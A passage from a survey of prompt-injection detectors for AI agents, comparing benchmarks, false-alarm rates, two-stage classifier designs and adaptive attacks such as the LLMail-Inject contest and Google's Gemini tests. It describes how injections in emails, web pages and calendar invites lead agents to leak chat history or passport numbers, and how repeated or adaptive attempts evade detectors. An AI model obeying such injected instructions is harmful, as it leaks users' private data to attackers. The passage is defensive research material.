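*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested 215 scenarios of this kind in 24 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A language model wrote each attack and could revise it after a failure. Without a detector, attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are higher than a random sample would give, because the benchmark includes only scenarios in which an attack had worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 during development.

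Two researchers at StackOne, a software vendor, trained a detector called AgentRedGuard on 660 injected tool responses and 3,070 harmless ones. They compared their own product with four others, using attacks from four applications left out of training.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 133) | Harmless responses flagged (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRedGuard | 132 | 0 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13 | 15 |
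| WildGuard | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison shows that the other detectors offer little protection against such attacks. But the 99% detection rate overstates how well AgentRedGuard works, because the same two Claude models wrote the attacks in its training and test data. It caught 85.5% of attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% of those written by Gemini 3 Flash. When Dingeto and Leeney left one of the three main types of attack out of the training data, the detector caught 82% to 89% of attacks of that type.

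The detector raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.7%. Those responses came from the same collection of runs as the harmless training examples, not from new applications. Dingeto and Leeney say the detector picks up recurring features of the attacks, such as audit notices and suspicious addresses. The harmless runs had apparently been stripped of footers like these, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would flag a company's genuine compliance notice.

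The AgentRedGuard detector cut the attack success rate for three agent models from 86–88% to 10–11% in scenarios where an attack had worked without it. The results table doesn't include the share of tasks the agents still completed. The detector took about 39 milliseconds per response on an ordinary processor, so speed wouldn't be an obstacle.

Dingeto and Leeney also tried adding the user's request to the input, which should help when an attack alters an authorised action. The new version caught every attack and raised no false alarms. But when they paired harmless responses with requests from attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of the responses, because it had learned which requests belonged to the attack data. After they corrected the training data, the classifier ignored the request. Sheltron's poor results with the user's request also suggest that adding it doesn't help, though two small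 models aren't enough evidence to be sure.

### Comparing results between studies

Prompt Guard 2 is the only detector that appears in all four studies, so it shows how much the result depends on the test.

| Test data | Model | False-positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tool outputs | 86M | 1% | 69.4% |
| τ-bench tool outputs | 86M | 1% | 57.9% |
| BrowseSafe web pages | 86M | about 0.4% | 22.1% |
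| BIPIA emails, tables and code | 86M | 1% | 10.4% |
| WAInjectBench text segments | 86M | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| AgentRedBench tool responses | 22M | 0 of 110 | 0% |

The first, second and fourth rows use a threshold chosen after the test to give a 1% false-positive rate, while the other three use a fixed setting. This difference probably explains only part of the range, since the results at a 1% false-positive rate alone run from 10% to 69%. The type of attack seems to matter more. AgentDojo's attacks address the model directly and often tell it to disregard its instructions. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to detect such language, which AgentRedBench's attacks avoid.

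The studies used different methods, but they found that detectors catch text that openly gives orders to an AI system much more easily than text that passes for ordinary content. They also found that Prompt Guard 2 rarely flags harmless tool outputs or web pages, although it flagged 15% of the security-related prompts in PIDS-Bench.

Published results also differ in what they measure, and adjusting a threshold can't resolve that. A false-positive rate of 1% may apply to each sentence on a page, each page or each of several tool outputs in a task, and each implies a different number of interruptions for the user. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's own evaluation of Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo reports how often attacks succeed when false alarms are allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. That figure can't be converted into a detection rate.

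Among the detectors, Horizon-Labs, BrowseSafe and AgentRedGuard had the best results, but each did best on inputs that resembled its own training data. None of these studies tested any two of the three on the same inputs.

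## Why do detectors flag harmless text, and what does it cost?

Developers label each training example as an injection or as harmless, but the label doesn't include the reason, so a detector can learn any feature that separates the two groups, even a single word. Suppose a training set has 10,000 injections and 10,000 harmless texts, and "ignore" occurs in 3,000 of the injections but only ten of the harmless texts. A detector that flags every text with the word makes just ten mistakes on harmless training examples, so correcting them would barely reduce its training error. After release, it will flag many messages from programmers who ask whether they can ignore a warning.

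An encoder can represent the difference between ignoring a warning and ignoring one's instructions, but it has few examples to learn from if its training data contains almost no harmless uses of the word "ignore".

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call the flagging of harmless text over-defence. They gave ProtectAI v2 a programmer's question about ignoring a warning, and it flagged the question as an injection. Most of the model's attention was on the word "ignore". Attention weights alone don't prove what caused a decision, so they also built a test set, NotInject, to measure how often trigger words lead to false alarms.

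### NotInject

To find trigger words, Li and Liu ranked the words in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless texts by frequency. They then calculated the difference for each word w,

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless texts and R_m its rank in the attacks. The most frequent word has rank 1, so a large difference means that a word is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had nothing to do with injection, which left 113.

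GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around these words. NotInject has 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and Li and Liu checked them all by hand. The topics include everyday questions, programming and fiction, and some sentences are not in English.

Li and Liu reported accuracies, which the table converts into shares flagged. The attacks and the ordinary harmless texts come from other benchmarks.

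| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset's detector | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

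ProtectAI v2 is the clearest case of over-defence, because it flagged NotInject texts three times as often as ordinary ones. The first three detectors also flagged most ordinary text, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. Prompt Guard's labels may also be partly responsible for its errors. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, found that Prompt Guard labelled even the word "hello!" as "injection". Prompt Guard's developers told them that the "jailbreak" label was closer to what they meant by prompt injection.

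Llama Guard 3 had the best NotInject result but missed more than 70% of the attacks. A detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score on NotInject, so the score means little without a detection rate.

### How PIGuard was trained against trigger words

Li and Liu also built PIGuard, which they first called InjecGuard. They fine-tuned an encoder on 20 public datasets and then looked for the words that it had wrongly learned to treat as attacks:

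1. They gave the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a bias.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts, each with one to three of the flagged tokens.
3. Li and Liu added these texts to the training data and trained the detector again from the beginning.

The detector flagged 24.8% of NotInject when trained on the public datasets alone. Li and Liu then added 435 generated examples to cover formats such as email, JSON and log files. This improved detection but raised the share of NotInject flagged to 35.7%. Adding the 1,000 harmless texts and retraining from scratch lowered it to 12.7% without making detection worse. When they instead continued training the existing detector on the same texts, the share only fell to 31.9%.

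PIGuard was not trained on any NotInject sentences, but the same model wrote both those sentences and harmless training text for PIGuard, building each example around one to three suspicious words. The result therefore mainly shows that the method works on this kind of text. Shire and Kim later found that hard harmless examples fixed false alarms on similar prompts but not on prompts from public collections. PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs.

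### False alarms by number of trigger words

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models on NotInject and reported the results by number of trigger words. These models are general safety filters for harmful requests and answers, not injection detectors. The table shows five of them.

| Model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
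| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite's false alarms rose from two to twelve out of 113 texts. The increases for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard come from only two to four texts, so they could easily be due to chance.

LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model. Most guards read a text and predict a label, whereas LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text is under each label. Its score is

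s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe),

and it flags the text if s is above zero. Every word contributes to both probabilities, which should make it harder for one suspicious word to decide the result. But ShieldGemma also had no false alarms, and it predicts labels in the usual way.

A detector that flags nothing in NotInject may still flag other harmless text. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, LLaDA-Guard flagged 12.1%. Even on texts like those in NotInject, a detector with no false alarms in 339 could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 1%. NotInject's sentences are also short, while agents read long documents. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates on long documents for DataSentinel, Attention Tracker and TaskTracker. Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may underestimate over-defence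 in specialised fields such as medicine and finance. Many harmless tool outputs that detectors flag, such as the password confirmation, also contain no instruction.

### When attacks are rare

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless inputs usually far outnumber attacks. Suppose a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs checks a million inputs.

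| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Both rows use the same detector. In the second, a reviewer has to read about 106 flags to find one attack.

This calculation is easier with odds. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, then

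odds that a flag is correct = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

A flag multiplies the odds that an input is an attack by the TPR divided by the FPR, which here is 95% / 1% = 95. If the odds start at 1 to 9,999, a flag raises them to 95 to 9,999. Raising the TPR to 100% would hardly improve these odds, but cutting the FPR to 0.1% would improve them tenfold. For half of the flags to be correct at this attack rate, the FPR would have to be below 0.01%.

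### PromptShield and very low false-positive rates

Jacob and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge detectors at false-positive rates well below 1%. They focus particularly on companies that host a model and screen everything sent to it. Much of that traffic is ordinary chat, which they count as harmless because users are unlikely to attack themselves. Their benchmark, PromptShield, mixes chat with requests from applications, and injections appear only in the application requests.

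They trained a detector of the same name on 20,000 examples, using several base models. They set each tested detector's threshold to reach each of four target false-positive rates, and measured the share of injections it caught at each rate.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
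| PromptShield, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.960 | 67.3% | 44.5% | 30.8% | 22.3% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa-v3 | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | no usable threshold |
| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | no usable threshold |

AUROC does not reliably show how many attacks a detector will catch at a low FPR. The DeBERTa version of PromptShield has a higher AUROC than the 1B Llama version but catches far fewer attacks at a 1% FPR. A developer's own figures can also be misleading. Meta had reported that Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% FPR, compared with 12.8% here.

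The best version of PromptShield catches fewer attacks when it is set to raise fewer false alarms. Given a million inputs that include 100 attacks, it would catch about 95 of the attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms at a 1% false positive rate. At a 0.05% rate, it would raise only about 500 false alarms but catch 48 attacks.

Adding chat to the training data reduces false alarms on chat messages, but the detector then misses more injections in application data. With thresholds set for a 0.05% false positive rate on application data, the detector trained on both kinds of data flagged 0.06% of chat messages and caught 53.7% of injections in application data. A version trained without chat flagged 0.32% of chat messages and caught 70.9% of the injections. A developer who protects a single application may therefore do better without the chat examples.

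These results probably overstate PromptShield's performance. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, which they say they should not have done. The test has about 24,000 inputs, so the 0.05% column depends on at most a dozen false alarms per detector. The training and test attacks use different phrases but many of the same basic strategies. The benchmark also leaves out tool calls and multi-step conversations, so its rates may not apply to agents.

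### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may receive dozens of inputs during one task, and the risk of a false alarm grows with each of them, as it does with the windows of a document. With a false-positive rate of f per input and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in n inputs is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False-positive rate per input | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
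| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

A detector that flags 1% of harmless inputs would interrupt about 39% of tasks with 50 inputs. To interrupt only 1% of those tasks, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.02%.

Checking every channel makes false alarms more likely because it adds inputs to check and includes channels where harmless instructions are common. Suppose a task has 45 ordinary tool outputs, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one false alarm interrupts the task is 4.4%. If the detector also checks five items from a to-do list or shared memory, and wrongly flags 5% of such items, the chance rises to 26%, almost entirely because of those five. Skipping them would leave attackers an unguarded route, so the developer needs a different threshold or detector for those channels.

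In practice, errors are correlated because a tool tends to return the same kind of text every time. In the extreme case, a detector with a 1% FPR flags every output in one task out of a hundred and none in the others. It then interrupts 1% of tasks, rather than the 39% expected if errors were independent, although the total number of false alarms is the same. For people who depend on the flagged tool, the agent never works, even when they try again. But the developer may be able to remove all of these false alarms with one change to the tool's format.

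AgentDojo gives some idea of how much errors cluster in practice. Its tasks average 3.5 tool outputs, so if errors were independent, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard would each block about 71% of tasks at their error rates. Liu measured 69% for ProtectAI v2 and 60% for PIGuard. Some of the difference comes from variation in task length, so the independence formula is a reasonable, though slightly pessimistic, estimate here.

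### What a false alarm costs

Akinrele and Gowda write that false alarms interrupt work, reduce trust in the safeguard and raise operating costs. Which of these effects matters most depends on what the harness does with a flagged input.

| Response | Cost if the flag is wrong | Result if the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Block the input | The agent loses everything in it and may be unable to finish the task | The attack fails, but any useful content around it is lost too |
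| Remove the suspect passage | The agent loses a few sentences, perhaps without the user noticing | The useful content survives if the detector found the right passage |
| Ask a person | The user has to stop and read | The user can stop the attack, if they still read the warnings |
| Run a second check | The agent waits, usually for a few seconds or less | The attack is caught unless the second check wrongly clears it |

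A false alarm does the most harm when the input is blocked. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes rephrase a request that a model has refused, whereas a blocked input never reaches the model. Users can't rephrase outside content, such as a client's email.

Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how much worse a successful attack is than a false alarm. In the example with 100 attacks in a million inputs, the detector blocks 9,999 harmless inputs to stop 95 attacks, or about 105 for each attack. Even if all 95 would have succeeded, blocking is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 105 times as much damage as a false alarm. If the agent would have obeyed only 3% of them, the detector blocks about 3,500 harmless inputs for each attack that would have succeeded. That could still be worthwhile before a bank transfer, but probably not for an agent that summarises news.

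A person can review one flag quickly, but reviewing all of them takes a long time. If each of the 10,094 flags took 30 seconds to read, reviewers would spend 84 hours on them, or 53 minutes for each attack found. A language model would need 3.4 hours of computing for the same flags if each review took 1.2 seconds, the time *MEMSAD* reported for GPT-4o-mini.

### Two detectors: both or either

A developer can combine two detectors so that the harness acts only if both flag an input, or so that it acts if either does. In the first arrangement, the second detector needs to check only what the first one flagged. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the result when the two make independent errors:

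TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂ and FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂.

The table applies this to two invented detectors and a million inputs with 100 attacks.

| Arrangement | TPR | FPR | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast detector alone | 98% | 5% | 98 | 49,995 |
| Slow detector alone | 97% | 2% | 97 | 19,998 |
| Both must flag | 95.1% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 |
| Either may flag | 99.9% | 6.9% | 100 | 68,993 |

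When both detectors must flag an input, the pair misses two or three more attacks but removes at least 95% of the false alarms. The slow detector also runs on only 5% of the inputs.

The slow detector clears far fewer false alarms if it makes many of the same mistakes as the fast one. If it repeats half of the fast detector's false alarms and judges the rest independently, about 25,500 harmless inputs remain flagged instead of 1,000. *Agentic Security* warns that shared mistakes are likely when both detectors come from the same family of models and differ only in their prompts.

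In *LlamaFirewall*, Meta's open-source framework, either of two detectors can stop the agent. In its main example, a user asks an agent to plan a beach holiday, and a travel site contains a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an attacker. The first detector, Prompt Guard 2, scans the page, and the harness drops the page if Prompt Guard 2 flags it. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the injection, a larger language model called AlignmentCheck may catch its effect by comparing the agent's reasoning with the user's goal. AlignmentCheck halts the agent if the reasoning moves from planning a holiday to collecting private messages.

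AlignmentCheck can therefore catch attacks that Prompt Guard 2 misses, but it doesn't correct Prompt Guard 2's false alarms, because a flagged page is removed before AlignmentCheck runs. AlignmentCheck can also add false alarms of its own. This arrangement suits a first detector that, like Prompt Guard 2 on tool outputs, rarely flags harmless text. Developers can also build their own sequences of checks in LlamaFirewall, such as one where a second detector reviews the first one's flags.

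### What a second check costs in practice

The best data on how much computing a second check can save comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks rather than injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get dangerous information from a chatbot, for example about chemical weapons. The data therefore doesn't show how well a second check would detect injections.

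According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier for the prompt, another for the answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
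| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the third design, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one, which runs on only about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Total compute was 5.4 times lower than for the single classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient large classifier, so using two stages roughly halved the compute.

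Replacing the small classifier with a linear probe on the chatbot's own activations removed most of what remained. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, it would have blocked too much traffic for any company to use it.

The two-stage designs reduced computation but did little to reduce refusals, which were already at 0.038% with a single classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the first version. But that 0.38% represents about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the rate for a similar earlier system in their own table is only 0.073%.

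The savings would shrink if a first detector flagged a much larger share of tool outputs than of chat messages. The probes that Kale and Vishwanath trained on matched examples would send 2% to 7% of AgentDojo's tool outputs for a second check, close to Anthropic's share. Most of the savings could therefore carry over to agents, although AgentDojo's outputs may be easier to classify than those from a real mailbox.

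### Which inputs to check again

A harness can cut costs further by sending only uncertain cases to the second detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. A prompted language model reviews inputs that score between them, and the probe decides the rest alone. Moving the thresholds farther apart sends more inputs to the language model and raises the cost.

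The width of this uncertain range has to fit the detector. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested ranges of 0.05 and 0.15 on either side of the threshold. On four of five datasets, the choice hardly affected accuracy. On the fifth, which concerned toxic language, the threshold was 0.15, so the wider range covered 0 to 0.30 and sent most texts to the slow stage. Average time rose from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds.

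However, checking only uncertain cases does little to fix over-defence, because detectors often give high scores to text they wrongly flag. DeBERTa-v3 did so in most of its false alarms on Shire and Kim's hard harmless prompts. A harness that acted on high scores without a second check would block nearly all of these wrongly flagged prompts. To correct the errors, it also has to send the highest-scoring text to the second detector.

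## How far do detectors hold against an attacker who adapts?

Researchers usually measure detection rates on static attacks, which they choose before the test. An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to change the next one. Suppose a test set has ten kinds of attack in equal numbers, and a detector always catches nine kinds but never the tenth. The detector has a 90% detection rate, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind gets past it every time.

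A static test estimates the average probability that the detector catches an attack in the test set. A well-informed attacker picks the attack that the detector is least likely to catch, among those that work on the agent. If the test attacks also work, the detector is no more likely to catch the chosen attack than the average test attack, so the static detection rate is an upper bound on the rate against such an attacker. The detector may catch attacks from someone less skilled, or someone who gets no feedback, more often than it catches the test attacks.

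### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gains by trying again. If the detector catches each attempt with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − qⁿ.

With q = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.366, or about 63%.

| Detection rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
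| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An injection that gets past the detector succeeds only if the agent obeys it. If the detector catches 99% of injections and the agent obeys 3% of those that reach it (roughly the average in Gray Swan's competition), the chance of at least one success is about 3% in 100 attempts and 26% in 1,000.

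A rate limit reduces n, the number of attempts an attacker can make. If a mail system accepts only ten messages from an unknown sender, the chance that at least one gets past the detector falls from 63% to about 10%. An attacker with ten addresses can still make 100 attempts.

Alerts can help against an attacker who makes repeated attempts. At a 99% detection rate, 100 attempts produce about 99 flags, and that many from one sender should stand out even among many false alarms. If the harness blocks a sender after the first flag, the attacker gets through only if the first message passes, which happens 1% of the time. If it blocks after the third flag, the chance is about 3%. But this works only if the harness can tie the flags to one sender and the attacker has to practise on the real system. Many detectors are freely available, so an attacker can practise on a private copy without alerting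 anyone.

Real attempts are also correlated. Most detectors give the same text the same score every time, so resending a message that the detector caught achieves nothing, and a light rewording will often get a similar score. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 63%. If those 100 attempts contain only five unrelated ideas, the chance is closer to 5%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of attacks from automated testing may contain the same attack many times over, so a test set of thousands can contain far fewer independent cases. But correlation helps an attacker who has many targets, because a text that passes a detector at one company will probably pass the same detector everywhere else.

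### LLMail-Inject: a contest against a defended assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote an email to the assistant's user, trying to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. The user then asked the assistant for a summary of recent messages or for information on a topic. At the hardest level, the message the assistant sent had to contain a confidential figure from another email.

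The contest had two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, and 839 people made 461,640 submissions. They knew which defence protected each level, learned how far each submission got, and faced no penalty for failure. A real attacker would seldom have such good conditions, although the participants couldn't see the assistant's replies.

The organisers used three detectors: Microsoft's text classifier Prompt Shield, the activation-based TaskTracker, and an LLM judge. They set each classifier to flag less than 5% of harmless test emails. Other levels used spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from instructions, or all the defences together.

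*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) cleaned the contest data and counted the submissions that reached each stage.

| Stage | Phase 1 (370,724 submissions) | Phase 2 (90,916 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| The email evaded the defence | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| The assistant called the mail tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
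| Full success | 0.814% | 0.337% |

The third row includes emails that a detector had flagged, because the organisers recorded the assistant's response to those too. In Phase 1, about 24,400 submissions made the assistant send the right message to the right address, and the detectors had flagged about 21,400 (88%) of these. The assistant called the tool for 19% of the flagged emails but only 4% of the unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attacker's goal. Some of the unflagged emails may also have been trial messages that would have failed anyway.

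A full-success rate below 1% makes the assistant look safer than it was, because teams could keep trying. The table shows the share of teams that eventually succeeded at the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. The average number of failures covers all levels and both of the contest's models, but includes only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average failures before first success | Recorded Phase 1 attacks caught in a later replay |
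|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported | not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 16.6% | not reported | 99.7% (the three detectors, without spotlighting) |

The judge caught 99.4% of the recorded attacks, yet nearly a third of the teams that attempted its hardest level beat it. Participants had aimed most of the recorded attacks at other defences, so most were not adapted to the judge. Repeated attempts alone would also explain much of the gap. With a miss rate of 0.6%, the chance of at least one miss in 506 independent attempts is 95%.

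However, the chance of success varied widely between attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the standard deviation of the number of failures before a success would be about as large as the average. For Prompt Shield it was 426, nearly five times the average, so some teams or levels needed only a few attempts and others needed thousands. A rate limit would have stopped the teams that needed many attempts but not those that needed only a few.

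For Phase 2, the organisers updated all three detectors, gave the model stricter instructions, and blocked paraphrases of Phase 1 attacks. No submission then defeated the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers made these changes together, the results don't show which change helped most. The attacks also changed between phases. In the replay, the original version of Prompt Shield caught 60.4% of the Phase 1 attacks but only 42.5% of those from Phase 2, whereas the original TaskTracker's rate rose from 76.1% to 89.6%.

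### A detector trained on the contest's stages

Hashmi and colleagues used these data to build an email detector. It scores the text by word counts and estimates whether an email would evade the defences, trigger a tool call, and produce the address and content the attacker wants. It also checks whether the email contains instructions for an action the user didn't request. A logistic regression combines these signals into one risk score.

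They first trained models to predict each stage and tested them in two ways. The first test used a random split, so the training and test emails came from the same mixture. In the second, harder test, the models were trained on Phase 1 and tested on Phase 2.

| Prediction | F1, random split | F1, Phase 1 to Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The email evades the defence | 0.821 | 0.457 |
| The assistant calls the tool | 0.527 | 0.077 |
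| Full success | 0.167 | 0.000 |
| The address is right, given a tool call | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| The content is right, given a tool call | 0.874 | 0.814 |

A developer who relied on the random split would have greatly overestimated how well the first three predictions hold up when attacks and defences change. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the last two are easier to learn, but much of that advantage comes from how common the "right" label is. In Phase 1, about 84% of tool calls had the right address, so a model that always predicted "right" would have an F1 of about 0.91. On Phase 2, the address model's AUROC was only 0.625.

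A detector trained on contest emails and BIPIA also showed over-defence, flagging 65.2% of NotInject's harmless sentences. After Hashmi and colleagues added some of those sentences to the training data, it flagged 0.6% of the rest. As with PIDS-Bench, the improvement may be limited to text that resembles the added examples.

The complete detector has one version for human review and a stricter one for blocking. The review version caught all 1,272 attacks in a set published by the chip maker NVIDIA, but it flagged 27.7% of NotInject. NVIDIA's set has no harmless examples, so the perfect score could partly reflect its format. The strict version flagged only 2.06% of NotInject but caught 2.33% of NVIDIA's attacks. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini caught 75.2% of those attacks and flagged 1.5% of NotInject. However, the strict version did better on BIPIA and needs no model call. Hashmi and colleagues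 found that their detector handled random harmless padding but was much weaker against an attacker who knew its learned weights.

### Google's static and adaptive tests

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google compared static and adaptive attacks on the same detector for Gemini models under controlled conditions, which the contest did not do. They used three automated methods that generate an injection, test it and revise it. In the static version, they ran these methods against Gemini 2.0 without a defence, then tried the resulting injections on the defended model. In the adaptive version, they kept the defence in place throughout the search. The agent had to summarise a calendar invitation, and the attacker wanted it to disclose the user's passport number.

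Four of the eight defences were detectors. The table gives the highest success rate that any of the three methods achieved against each detector. An attack counts as successful only if the detector also missed it.

| Detector | What it examines | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | How improbable the retrieved text is | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | The retrieved text and the response, using the agent's own model | 44.2% | 66.2% |
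| Retrieved-data classifier | The retrieved text and the response, using a separate model | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | The user's request and the response, without the retrieved text | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive search raised the highest success rate against two of the detectors and lowered it against the other two. Across all eight defences, it did at least as well as the static one in 16 of 24 combinations of defence and method. The researchers suspect that a defended system sometimes gives the search poor feedback, even though successful attacks exist. An attacker can use whichever injection works, so the 68.2% success rate against the retrieved-data classifier is a better guide to its weakness than the 14.8% rate. A detector isn't necessarily robust just because an adaptive attack fails against it.

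The user-instruction classifier did best by far. It never receives the attacker's text directly, so an injection is less likely to mislead it as well as the agent. However, it checks the agent's response rather than the input, and it can flag an attack only if the response doesn't fit the user's request. The researchers warn that such classifiers probably benefit from the simplicity of the test, where every attack needs one additional function call, and may do worse on more complex attacks.

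Static tests can also overstate a model's own resistance. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 on injection examples, 18% of a set of old attacks succeeded against it, compared with 92% against Gemini 2.0. New attacks adapted to Gemini 2.5 reached a 94.6% success rate in the calendar test.

Adaptive attacks also got past defences in other tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that a group of defences that included PIGuard had low attack success rates on static tests but rates of up to 50% on adaptive ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on one type of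 web agent protected by SnapGuard, the screenshot detector, succeeded 15.9% of the time without adaptation and 80.6% with it.

### Where detectors are weak

Detectors miss some attacks because the text has been altered in a way that preserves its meaning. Developers can reduce these misses by training detectors on altered text. The PIDS-Bench detectors, for example, had high recall on familiar kinds of obfuscation. A new kind of alteration may still get through, and detectors can also miss attacks in an unfamiliar input format, as the tests on tool outputs showed.

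Hostile content that reads as ordinary information is harder to catch. In WAInjectBench, PromptArmor missed every hostile web text that lacked an explicit instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that many of the contest's successful attacks read like normal work emails. They suggest that detectors consider whom an instruction addresses, which actions fit the task, and whether the user asked for the proposed action.

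### What a detector contributes despite its misses

Few attackers get the feedback that the contest provided or have the patience for 500 attempts. The injections researchers found on the open web were mostly crude, and a detector that stops those with little overhead is useful even if an expert can defeat it. In the contest, the detectors flagged most of the emails that would otherwise have succeeded. Their alerts can also reveal an attack in time for the operator to block the source.

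Defences outside the model can limit the damage from injections that detectors still miss, without recognising the attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one of these defences, called Progent. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time in the standard test and 2.6% in an adaptive one. The adaptive test used a single hand-written attack, so a persistent attacker might do better.

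### Firewalls around the tools

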